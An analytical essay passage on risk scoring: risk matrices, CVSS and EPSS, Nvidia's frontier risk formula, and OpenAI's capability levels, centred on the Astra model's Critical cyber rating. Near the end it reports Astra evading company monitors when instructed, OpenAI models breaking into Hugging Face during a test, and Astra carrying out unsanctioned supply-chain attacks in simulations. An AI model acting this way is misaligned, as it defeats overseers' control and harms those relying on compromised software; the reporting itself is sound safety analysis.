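For AI risk, the main weakness of this research is that it mostly covers near-term questions with answers that can be checked. The average tournament forecast came 76 days before its question closed. The Canadian forecasts looked ahead about a year at most, and most statements in the survey of officials concerned current facts that the researchers could check immediately. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show whether precision helps with forecasts several years ahead. The tournament's organisers also had to write every question so that a judge could settle it later, which is difficult for something like a gradual loss of human control over AI systems. These studies are good evidence that people can put useful numbers on next year's politics, but they provide little evidence about whether people can do the same for an AI catastrophe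 in the next thirty years.

The scoring methods are also least informative about rare disasters. Suppose the true chance of a $100 million disaster is 0.1%, and an analyst rounds it to 3%, the midpoint of the lowest American category. The expected loss rises from $100,000 to $3 million, so a government that set its budget by the rounded figure could spend thirty times too much. But the analyst's expected Brier score worsens by less than 0.001, so the mistake would barely show in a tournament's results.

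## Risk matrices and software vulnerability scores

A risk matrix is a grid with categories of likelihood along one side and categories of severity along the other. Assessors put each hazard in a cell, and the cell's colour or score sets its priority. An intelligence estimate has to convey only a likelihood, but a matrix combines a word like "unlikely" with another like "severe" into one rating. Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) reports that organisations use these grids for terrorism, road building and climate change, partly because national and international standards encouraged them. Pickering's *Risk matrices* notes that people also use them to show that a control has reduced a risk.

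### Different risks in one cell

Many organisations number the likelihood and severity categories and multiply the two numbers to score a risk. In the grid below, the upper limit of each category is about ten times that of the one before. Each cell shows the score and the range of expected yearly loss for the hazards that belong there.

| | Minor (1): under $1 million | Serious (2): $1–10 million | Severe (3): $10–100 million |
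|---|---|---|---|
| Likely (3): 10–100% a year | 3: up to $1 million | 6: $100,000 to $10 million | 9: $1 million to $100 million |
| Possible (2): 1–10% a year | 2: up to $100,000 | 4: $10,000 to $1 million | 6: $100,000 to $10 million |
| Rare (1): under 1% a year | 1: up to $10,000 | 2: up to $100,000 | 3: up to $1 million |

A 1% chance of losing $1 million and a 10% chance of losing $10 million both fit in the central cell, although the second has an expected loss 100 times as large. This problem, called range compression, is one of 24 that Krisper (2021) lists in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*.

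The grid can also put risks in the wrong order. A 2% chance of losing $2 million has an expected loss of $40,000 and scores 4. A 0.9% chance of losing $90 million has an expected loss of $810,000 and scores 3. An owner who followed the scores would deal with the first hazard before the second, even though the second has an expected loss about 20 times as large.

Such mistakes are possible over much of the grid. Its nine cells form 36 pairs, of which only 13 have ranges that don't overlap. In the other 23, the two cells either have the same score or could contain hazards that the scores rank backwards. According to Talbot's (2018) summary of Cox's general result, a matrix will seldom show clearly and correctly which of two randomly chosen hazards is larger.

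Cox also warned that a matrix can be worse than useless when likely hazards tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe. For example, a simpler grid might split likelihood at 50% and loss at $50 million, rating a hazard "medium" if one of the two is above its threshold and "low" if neither is. A 65% chance of losing $10 million is then medium, with an expected loss of $6.5 million, while a 40% chance of losing $35 million is low, with an expected loss of $14 million. If the percentage and the loss in millions add up to 75 for every hazard on the list, as they do for these two, every medium hazard has a smaller expected loss than every low one, and the owner would do better to set priorities at random.

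Careful colouring prevents some of these errors. At a minimum, every red hazard should have a larger expected loss than every green one. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's work on when a matrix's ranking agrees with the underlying numbers. To meet this minimum requirement, a matrix can't have a red cell that shares an edge with a green one. Suppose "possible and severe" is red and "rare and severe" is green. A 1.1% chance of losing $11 million, an expected loss of $121,000 a year, would then be red, while the $810,000 hazard from the earlier example would be green. The matrix therefore needs a band of yellow cells between the two colours, which leaves fewer cells for telling risks apart.

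### Why the products have no stable order

Relabelling the categories can also reverse a ranking based on multiplied category numbers, as it can with other arithmetic on ordinal ratings. The two hazards above scored 4 (2 × 2) and 3 (1 × 3). If the organisation had numbered its severity categories 1, 2 and 5, they would have scored 4 and 5.

Choosing different numbers for a risk matrix's categories can reverse the order of two cells unless one cell is at least as high as the other on both scales. In a five-by-five grid, 100 of the 300 pairs of cells can be reversed this way, because each cell in the pair is higher on one scale.

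If each step is tenfold, the organisation should add the category numbers, because they work like counts of zeros, and multiplying two quantities adds their zeros. Addition gives 4 to "likely and minor", "possible and serious" and "rare and severe", which fits their shared upper limit of $1 million. Multiplication ranks "possible and serious" above the other two for no good reason. But an organisation that knows its steps are tenfold already has rough probabilities and losses, and might as well use them directly.

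### Matrices as a way to run a meeting

Talbot accepts that matrices have many limitations but defends them as a tool for workshops. They prompt discussion, which Talbot thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating itself, and they present a lot of information concisely. They also need little data, so a group can fill one in for hazards with no historical record.

This is a reasonable defence of using the grid as an agenda for discussion, but people could have the same discussion without multiplying scores. A commentary from the information company Wolters Kluwer argues that time spent debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent mapping accident scenarios and checking the most important controls.

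Workshop participants who settle on "unlikely" may also mean different probabilities by it, possibly disagreeing as much as Kent's board did over "serious possibility". In the experiments on climate reports, readers interpreted probability terms differently even with the definitions in front of them. Cox noted in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions.

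### How CVSS turns categories into a score

Software security allows a better test of ratings against probabilities, because the same flaws get both and some outcomes are known within weeks. Security flaws, or vulnerabilities, get an identifier in a public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which now has more than 318,000 entries. Companies can't fix them all, and research cited in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) found that they fix about 15.5% of their open vulnerabilities in a month.

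The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) publishes two systems that help organizations choose which software vulnerabilities to fix first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will observe an attempt to exploit it within the next 30 days.

For a CVSS score, an assessor answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw, and each answer has a numerical weight. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out the formulas for version 3. If the damage stays within the part of the system that contains the flaw, they are

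Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)],

where *C*, *I* and *A* are the weights for damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The base score is the sum of exploitability and impact, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

A flaw scores 9.8 if anyone on the internet can easily exploit it without an account or help from a user, and it gives the attacker full control. Its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89. Each kind of damage is rated "high", which has a weight of 0.56, so the impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 5.87. The total is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. If a user must first click on something, the last weight in the exploitability formula falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score falls to 8.8.

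A CVSS score is an index. "Exploitability" means how easy an attack would be, and the calculation doesn't use the number of attackers who have tried. Hellsten and colleagues describe a survey of 196 professional CVSS users in which people rated the same flaws differently from one another and changed their own ratings over time.

NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database, states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". The *cvss v40 user guide* (2023) has a section on the base score headed "Measures Severity, not Risk". Users of version 4.0 can add information about current threats and their own systems, but if they leave it out, the calculation assumes the worst, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification. A company that fixes everything with a base score of 7 or more is therefore mislabelling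 a worst-case severity score as a measure of risk, despite the documentation.

### How EPSS gets a probability

EPSS is based on daily records of which software flaws attackers tried to exploit. Security companies and non-profit groups collect these records from sensors on networks around the world. For version 3, Jacobs and colleagues gathered 6.4 million observations, covering 12,243 flaws over six and a half years. They trained a model on 1,477 features of each flaw, including its age, its vendor, its CVSS answers and whether anyone had published code to exploit it. The model is a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

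The team trained the final model on data up to 31 October 2022, used it to predict exploitation in the 30 days from 1 December, and compared the predictions with what the sensors recorded. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.0162. About 4% of all flaws were exploited in that period, so giving every flaw a 4% chance would have scored about 0.04. The team also grouped the flaws by predicted probability and found that the observed frequencies closely matched the predictions, which is better evidence of calibration than the Brier score alone.

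A calibrated probability can be used in further calculations. Suppose a server has 50 flaws, and each has an independent 1% chance that sensors somewhere will record an attempt to exploit it. The chance of a recorded attempt on at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. This figure would be the same for a server that no attacker can reach. The owner still has to estimate the chance of an attack on this particular server and the damage if it succeeds.

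Multiplying EPSS by CVSS does not give a flaw's expected damage, because CVSS scores don't measure how many times more damage one flaw would do than another. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 and a 1% chance of exploitation gets 0.098, while one with a score of 4.9 and a 3% chance gets 0.147. The first flaw should still take priority if it would do ten times as much damage as the second, but not if it would do only twice as much.

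### Which score finds the exploited flaws?

In *Introducing EPSS v4*, Empirical Security, which develops EPSS, compares the two systems on about 239,000 flaws. It set the EPSS threshold so that both rules would cover roughly the same share of the flaws that attackers tried to exploit in the following 30 days.

| Rule | Flaws to fix | Exploited flaws covered | Fixes that went to exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
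| CVSS of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | About 6% |
| EPSS version 4 | 6% | About the same | 47% |

A company with all of these flaws would have to fix about 121,000 of them under the CVSS rule and 14,000 under the EPSS rule. This is a large advantage for EPSS, although the test uses the kind of outcome that EPSS, unlike CVSS, was designed to predict.

FIRST began publishing EPSS version 5 on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* compares how well versions 4 and 5 rank exploited flaws above the rest. On the same data, version 5 scores 0.633 and version 4 scores 0.514, a 23% improvement in discrimination. Guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The company also refined the calibration but gives no figure for it.

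EPSS had a smaller and less consistent advantage in an independent test. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) reconstructed each flaw's CVSS version 3 and EPSS version 4 scores as they stood 30 days after the flaw's publication, and selected the top 5% of flaws on each system. They then counted how many of these the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in the next 180 days.

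| Flaws published | Selected by each system | Later listed by CISA | Found by EPSS | Found by CVSS | Range for CVSS if ties are broken differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 3–9 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 1–5 |

A random 5% of the 2025 flaws would have included about two of the 40, so both systems did better than chance. EPSS did better than CVSS in 2025 however the ties were broken. The 2026 result is too close to favour either. In each period, more than half of the flaws that CISA later listed were on neither system's list.

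CVSS produces ties because it has at most 101 possible scores, and any flaw that gets the answers in the example above scores exactly 9.8. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws were tied at that score for the last 1,678 places on the list. Martinuz and Ceravolo chose the ones published earliest, so most of the list was filled by publication date. EPSS had at most 19 flaws tied at any cut-off they tested.

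A flaw's CVSS score can also depend on who assigns it. CVE-2025-68613 first had a score of 9.9 from an outside provider and an EPSS probability of 3.5%, and both systems selected it a week after publication. By day 30, the National Vulnerability Database had scored it 8.8, which dropped it from the CVSS list, while its EPSS probability had risen to 63.8%. CISA listed it in March 2026. Outside providers supplied the CVSS scores for 62.8% of the 2025 flaws, and without those scores CVSS would have found one of the 40 instead of five. In April 2026, NIST announced that it would no longer aim to analyse every new flaw, so users will probably depend even more on outside scores.

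A flaw with a low EPSS probability can still be exploited. Hellsten and colleagues cite *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), which found that only 19.9% of the flaws later listed as exploited had ever had an EPSS probability above 50%. This is a problem for a company that fixes only flaws above 50%, but it doesn't show that the probabilities are wrong. If 100,000 flaws each have a 1% chance of exploitation, about 1,000 will be exploited, and a perfectly calibrated model will have given each of them 1%.

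### Only observed attempts count

The biggest limitation of EPSS is its definition of exploitation. The sensors record attempts, whether or not they succeed and even if the target doesn't have the flaw. Some of the traffic comes from researchers, though Jacobs and colleagues think the share is small. Most sensors detect only attacks they are programmed to recognise, and they mainly monitor systems connected to the internet. They are less suited to detecting attacks on medical devices or industrial equipment.

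EPSS probabilities for such equipment are therefore hard to interpret. Hellsten and colleagues compared scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers disrupted in 2015. They suggest that EPSS probabilities for substation devices are very low because it is hard to make money from attacking them. Their explanation may be right, but a lack of sensors would also produce low probabilities, and a government worried about sabotage would need to know which explanation is correct.

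Outsiders also can't fully check how the model works. A member of the EPSS working group calls the process opaque in a critique published by CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and warns that data donations could stop at any time. Empirical Security reports that version 3 of the model became slightly less accurate over two years. Anthropic has recommended EPSS to help security teams prepare for a surge of flaws found with AI. But if AI also makes exploits easier to write, a model trained on older attacks could give probabilities that are too low until its developers retrain it.

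### The NIST proposal for past exploitation

EPSS is also a poor guide to flaws that attackers have already exploited. Its developers exclude recent attack activity from the model's inputs because they found that including it worsened its predictions of new exploitation. They advise ignoring EPSS when there is direct evidence of attacks. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a NIST white paper (Mell and Spring, 2025), concludes that EPSS probabilities for previously exploited flaws are too low. It describes the model as blind to past exploitation, a slight overstatement, since version 3 used membership of CISA's catalogue as an input.

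They propose a new metric, LEV, for the probability that someone has already observed exploitation of a flaw. It divides the flaw's history into 30-day windows and combines the EPSS probability *p* at the start of each:

LEV = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

If the last window is shorter, the calculation reduces its probability in proportion. One flaw in a WordPress plugin had 20 windows with probabilities between 0 and 16%, mostly around 5%. The calculated chance that it was not exploited in any window is about 30%, so its LEV is 70%.

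LEV can be too high, although Mell and Spring present it as a lower bound. Suppose that attackers exploit the same 5% of flaws every month and never exploit the others, and that the model can't tell them apart. A forecast of 5% for each flaw is perfectly calibrated every month. After 20 months, the formula gives 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, although only 5% of the flaws have ever been exploited. The formula treats each monthly forecast as a new chance of attack, but the forecasts all repeat the same uncertainty about which flaws attackers exploit. Mell and Spring acknowledge that wrongly assuming independence could amplify errors, and that LEV's margin of error is unknown because they lacked the data to test it.

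They also suggest a "composite probability", which is the highest of a flaw's EPSS probability, its LEV and its KEV value (1 if it is in the catalogue and 0 if not). For the WordPress flaw, this is 70%, although EPSS gave it an 8% chance of exploitation in the next 30 days. If LEV were accurate, 70% would be the minimum chance that the flaw has been exploited or soon will be. A company that read the 70% as the chance of an attack in the next 30 days would overestimate that chance almost ninefold.

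### Nvidia's score from 1 to 64

At least one AI developer multiplies category scores in its safety framework. Nvidia, which makes most of its money from AI chips but also develops models, describes its method in Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*. The framework has applied since August 2025, when the company was not developing any frontier models. It scores each hazard as

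Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability).

| Factor | Scores |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | Easily detected 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent 2 |
| Predictability | Localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

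The lowest possible score is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and the highest is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. A template in the framework shows a disinformation hazard falling from 49 to 5 after Nvidia blocks toxic prompts, limits how fast people can use the model and adds a watermark to its output. No combination of the listed scores gives 49, so the figure is probably only illustrative. The nearest possible score is 48, for example from a hazard with high probability that is permanent, instantaneous, latent and uniform:

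4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 1) = 48.

If the controls make the hazard very improbable, gradual and merely hard to detect, the score becomes

1 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 5.

The framework doesn't attach probabilities to its frequency categories, so what looks like a 90% reduction in risk may not be one. Going from "high" to "very low" always divides the score by four, whether the probability fell from 50% to 20% or from 50% to 0.01%.

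The formula doesn't give a stable ranking of hazards, because the order can depend on the number assigned to a category. This matters even if Simkin and colleagues don't intend the scores as exact amounts, since they write that the exact quantity of each risk offers little insight and that comparing relative risk across models is far more valuable. Among hazards that are gradual, hard to detect and uniform, a transient one with medium probability scores 3 × (0.5 + 0.5) × 2 = 6, and a permanent one with very low probability scores 1 × (2 + 0.5) × 2 = 5. If Nvidia had given "permanent" a 4 instead of a 2, the second hazard would score 9 and rank first.

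The severity part of the formula also leaves out the size of the harm. A sudden, permanent loss of one customer's files gets the same severity score as a sudden accident that kills a thousand people. A permanent harm that develops gradually gets 2.5, less than the 3 for a sudden harm that comes and goes, which is strange for a framework meant to cover chemical and biological weapons.

Nvidia's preliminary assessment makes better use of categories. It rates a model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy, and the highest rating determines how much oversight the model gets. A model rated 4 needs approval from the head of a business unit. A model rated 5, as any frontier model would be, needs approval from an independent committee such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee. Nvidia could relabel the five levels 1, 2, 3, 10 and 20 without changing any decisions. Nvidia still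 has to judge whether a 3 for use in healthcare deserves the same scrutiny as a 3 for the ability to discover molecules, but people can debate that directly, without first working out what a product of scores means.

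## OpenAI's High and Critical capability levels

Like Nvidia, OpenAI sorts its models into categories that determine how cautiously it treats each one. Its two levels, High and Critical, describe what a model can do. In September 2026 OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time, because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and released it two days later. The rating did not include an estimate of how likely a serious attack was.

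### What the two levels mean

The levels come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy that the company first published in December 2023. It covers abilities that could lead to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three categories:

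| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process for a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plans and executes new kinds of attack |
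| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

In general, a High capability significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical capability could create a new route with no precedent. OpenAI must protect a High model with security controls during development and "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards, so it committed to halting further development of any Critical model until it specified them.

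High and Critical are capability thresholds that form a two-level ordinal scale within each category. They don't show whether a model rated High in biology is more dangerous than one rated Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI associates the High level in biology with a "significantly increased likelihood" of terrorist attacks, but doesn't give the starting likelihood or the size of the increase.

The levels are only loosely tied to probabilities, since a second OpenAI policy pairs almost the same description of a model with a different probability of harm. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, describes its top cyber tier in almost the same words as the Critical level. But it covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Incidents of at least that size must be at least as likely as the much larger ones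 in the *Preparedness Framework*, and are probably far more likely.

### From four levels to two

The 2023 framework also had "low" and "medium" levels. OpenAI dropped them in 2025 because they had not affected its decisions in practice. This was sensible, since the main effect of a level that triggers no action is that readers may misinterpret it. The update also removed persuasion from the tracked categories and made nuclear and radiological threats a subject for further research.

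OpenAI also changed its rule for releasing models. According to Fortune (2025), the company had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk", but would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

Fortune's wording reflects an older confusion between capability and risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, noted that OpenAI had called its 2023 levels "risk thresholds" although it defined them by what models could do. The 2025 version calls them capability thresholds, but people still read "High" as "high risk".

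### How Astra became Critical

On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two criteria:

- It is able to "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", and to do so "without human intervention" against "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about.
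- It is able to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person supplies "only a high level desired goal".

OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. It was already under pressure because other OpenAI models had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in some training and said its largest planned training run was still on hold. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework, which OpenAI had expected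 to update before any model reached the Critical level.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold, based on automated tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this version than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In the expert-led tests, it took control of a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

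These are impressive results, but it still took judgement to get from one browser and one operating system to "many" critical systems. The security company Irregular tested the model separately. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the following success rates on attacks against real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
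| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra was clearly better, but whether a model that solves no Elite challenges reaches the Critical level depends on how those challenges compare with OpenAI's criteria. The difficulty labels also may not rank the challenges correctly, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

Later evidence favoured OpenAI's judgement. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network, and said this supported the Critical rating. AISI has acknowledged that its simulated networks lack the active defenders and other protections of well-defended real ones, so the result is stronger evidence of the models' skill than of how often they would succeed against an actively defended company.

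### How "cannot rule out" works

Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would cover almost any model, because a failed test doesn't prove that an ability is absent. Testers might have used the wrong prompts or tools. OpenAI therefore sets "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have reached a level, and then makes an overall judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how this worked for the High level in biology:

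| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The thresholds come from human experts' scores. OpenAI counts refusals as successes because a model may be able to answer questions it has been trained to refuse. On the hands-on test, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly. OpenAI credited it with another 16 that it had refused or only partly answered, which raised its score from well below the threshold to above it. Three of the four scores were above their thresholds, so OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution, and added that laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

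Astra fell short of the thresholds on all four tests for the Critical level in biology, so OpenAI did not treat it as Critical there. OpenAI said that three of those thresholds were hard to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It rated Astra below High in AI self-improvement.

Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity is therefore a positive finding, while its High rating in biology is a precaution, but readers can't tell this from the labels. With a confidence rating beside each level, like the climate panel's, readers could see how good the evidence was.

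The precaution itself makes sense as a decision under uncertainty. Let *p* be the probability that a model has a Critical ability, *D* the cost of delaying and restricting a model that turns out not to have it, and *H* the expected harm from failing to protect a model that does. Treating the model as Critical is cheaper on average when *pH* is larger than (1 − *p*)*D*, which means when

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*).

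If an unnecessary delay would cost $100 million and a missing safeguard $9.9 billion, the company should act whenever *p* exceeds 1%. At 5%, it should restrict the model even though the model probably lacks the ability. If *H* were $3.3 billion, the cut-off would rise to about 3%, and the company should still act at 5%. A rough estimate of the harm is therefore enough for this decision, although someone still has to judge that the harm is in the billions of dollars, not the millions.

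OpenAI uses a similar rule for alarms during training. If its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

Outsiders can easily mistake a precaution for a finding. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) correctly reported in August that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote only that Astra "may meet" the threshold, but Fortune (2026) reported the same day that it had "met" it. OpenAI reached that conclusion two weeks later, but it could have found that Astra did not meet the threshold.

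### What the rating leaves open

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September after concluding that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. It limited the most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers at first, trained the model to refuse more harmful requests, and added monitoring that could stop Astra from taking unauthorized actions. These safeguards didn't change the rating, because Astra's underlying abilities were the same.

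The risk could vary enormously between two releases of the same Critical model. In this hypothetical comparison, only the first three rows are assumptions:

| | Restricted release | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups that try to misuse the model each year | 10 | 1,000 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 0.1% | 10% |
| Chance that a group that gets past them causes a serious incident | 1% | 1% |
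| Expected serious incidents a year | 0.0001 | 1 |

The open release is 10,000 times as dangerous. A Critical model under tight restrictions could also be safer than a High model that anyone can use freely.

OpenAI published some evidence about the second row. When it tested attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation shows why a refusal rate alone can't establish that the risk is small. It isn't an estimate of how often attackers succeed, because real attempts aren't independent, the test requests were unusually hard to refuse, and other safeguards might catch what the model lets through.

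In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to, and that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

The level also doesn't cover what a model tends to do when nobody has told it to cause harm. In OpenAI's tests with tempting but forbidden targets, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of cases and Astra never did, so OpenAI had good grounds for calling Astra better behaved on those tests. But the tests were a poor guide to Astra's behaviour in AISI's simulations. AISI found in September that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people rely on, more often in these simulations than earlier OpenAI models did.

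OpenAI has not published a number for "sufficiently minimize". Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the model's capabilities, the effectiveness of each safeguard and the risk that already exists from other companies' models. The group recommends release if it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism seems right, because two careful reviewers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the remaining risk must be as low as 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

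Outsiders may soon know more about the safeguards. Four organisations began independent evaluations of OpenAI's alignment, safeguards and monitoring in November 2026, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

### Capability thresholds against risk thresholds

A risk threshold, which Koessler and colleagues define as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, would supply the missing number. They give examples from other industries. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's annual risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

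The main argument for risk thresholds is that people care about harm, and capabilities matter only because they can lead to it. A company that sets capability thresholds without estimating risk may be strict about a mostly harmless ability and lax about a dangerous one. Risk thresholds express the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, such as expected deaths, so the company can compare them. They also make it harder for a company to see a risk estimate first and then decide that the risk is acceptable.

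Suppose a regulator limits the yearly chance of a serious incident to 0.1%, and 1% of the groups that get past a model's safeguards would cause one. If 50 groups a year try, the safeguards must stop 99.8% of them, because 50 × 0.2% × 1% = 0.1%. That figure would give "sufficiently minimize" a definite meaning. But if 500 groups try, the safeguards must stop 99.98%, and a company that assumed 50 would let through ten times too many.

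Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are extremely hard to make for a general-purpose technology. Risk thresholds also give companies an incentive to produce low estimates, and someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable in exchange for the benefits. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend setting risk thresholds first, using them to help choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on those for decisions about particular models. As risk estimates improve, companies and regulators could use them more directly.

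OpenAI's framework already contains a sort of risk threshold in the phrase "sufficiently minimize". Koessler and colleagues allow for qualitative thresholds of this kind, such as "only proceed if risk is deemed low", but add that regulators in other industries rarely seem to use them.

Google DeepMind also uses capability thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels". These are levels at which a model could pose a severe risk without safeguards. OpenAI uses "Critical" only for its higher level, so it wouldn't necessarily give that rating to a model that reaches one of Google DeepMind's levels. Anthropic has capability thresholds too, but it also publishes ratings of overall risk.

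### The Oxford proposals

A year later, experts from government, industry, universities and civil society met at Oxford to discuss common standards for risk tiers, which are categories of expected harm with safeguards chosen in advance. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) report in *Risk Tiers* that companies should use numerical estimates where they can. Where they can't, they should define tiers by how much of a harmful scenario has happened, and use capabilities only if scenarios don't work either. Schuett co-wrote both papers, and they differ mostly in emphasis, since Koessler and colleagues also wanted companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds.

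The Oxford group considered cybersecurity well suited to numerical estimates, its first choice, because the field has established methods and reporting systems, and minor AI-enabled attacks will probably come before major ones and provide data. OpenAI says in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates the probability and severity of cyber harm, but it defines its tiers by capability, the group's last choice.

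The case for numerical estimates is stronger at the High level than at the Critical level. High cyber capabilities mostly increase the volume of familiar attacks. Analysts can study how often these attacks occur and what they cost, and several groups have built numerical models of them. OpenAI defines Critical capabilities partly by their lack of precedent, so past incidents are much less useful for assessing them.

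### When to prefer a level to a guess

A capability level is better than a guessed probability when testers can observe the ability and the ability alone justifies the action. In August OpenAI had to decide whether to isolate Astra's testing environment and restrict access to the model. If its experts' estimates of the yearly chance of a catastrophe had ranged from 0.01% to 10%, averaging them would have helped little with that decision. Evidence that Astra could break into well-protected systems was much more useful, and other testers could check it.

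Levels are worse for deciding whether to release a model or how much to spend on safeguards, and for estimating how much risk several companies' models create together. These judgments depend on the number of attackers and the strength of the safeguards, so even a wide probability range with stated assumptions would be more useful than the word "Critical". The word also becomes less informative as models improve. Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same cyber rating, and so would a future model that could do a hundred times as much damage, because OpenAI has no higher level.

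## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

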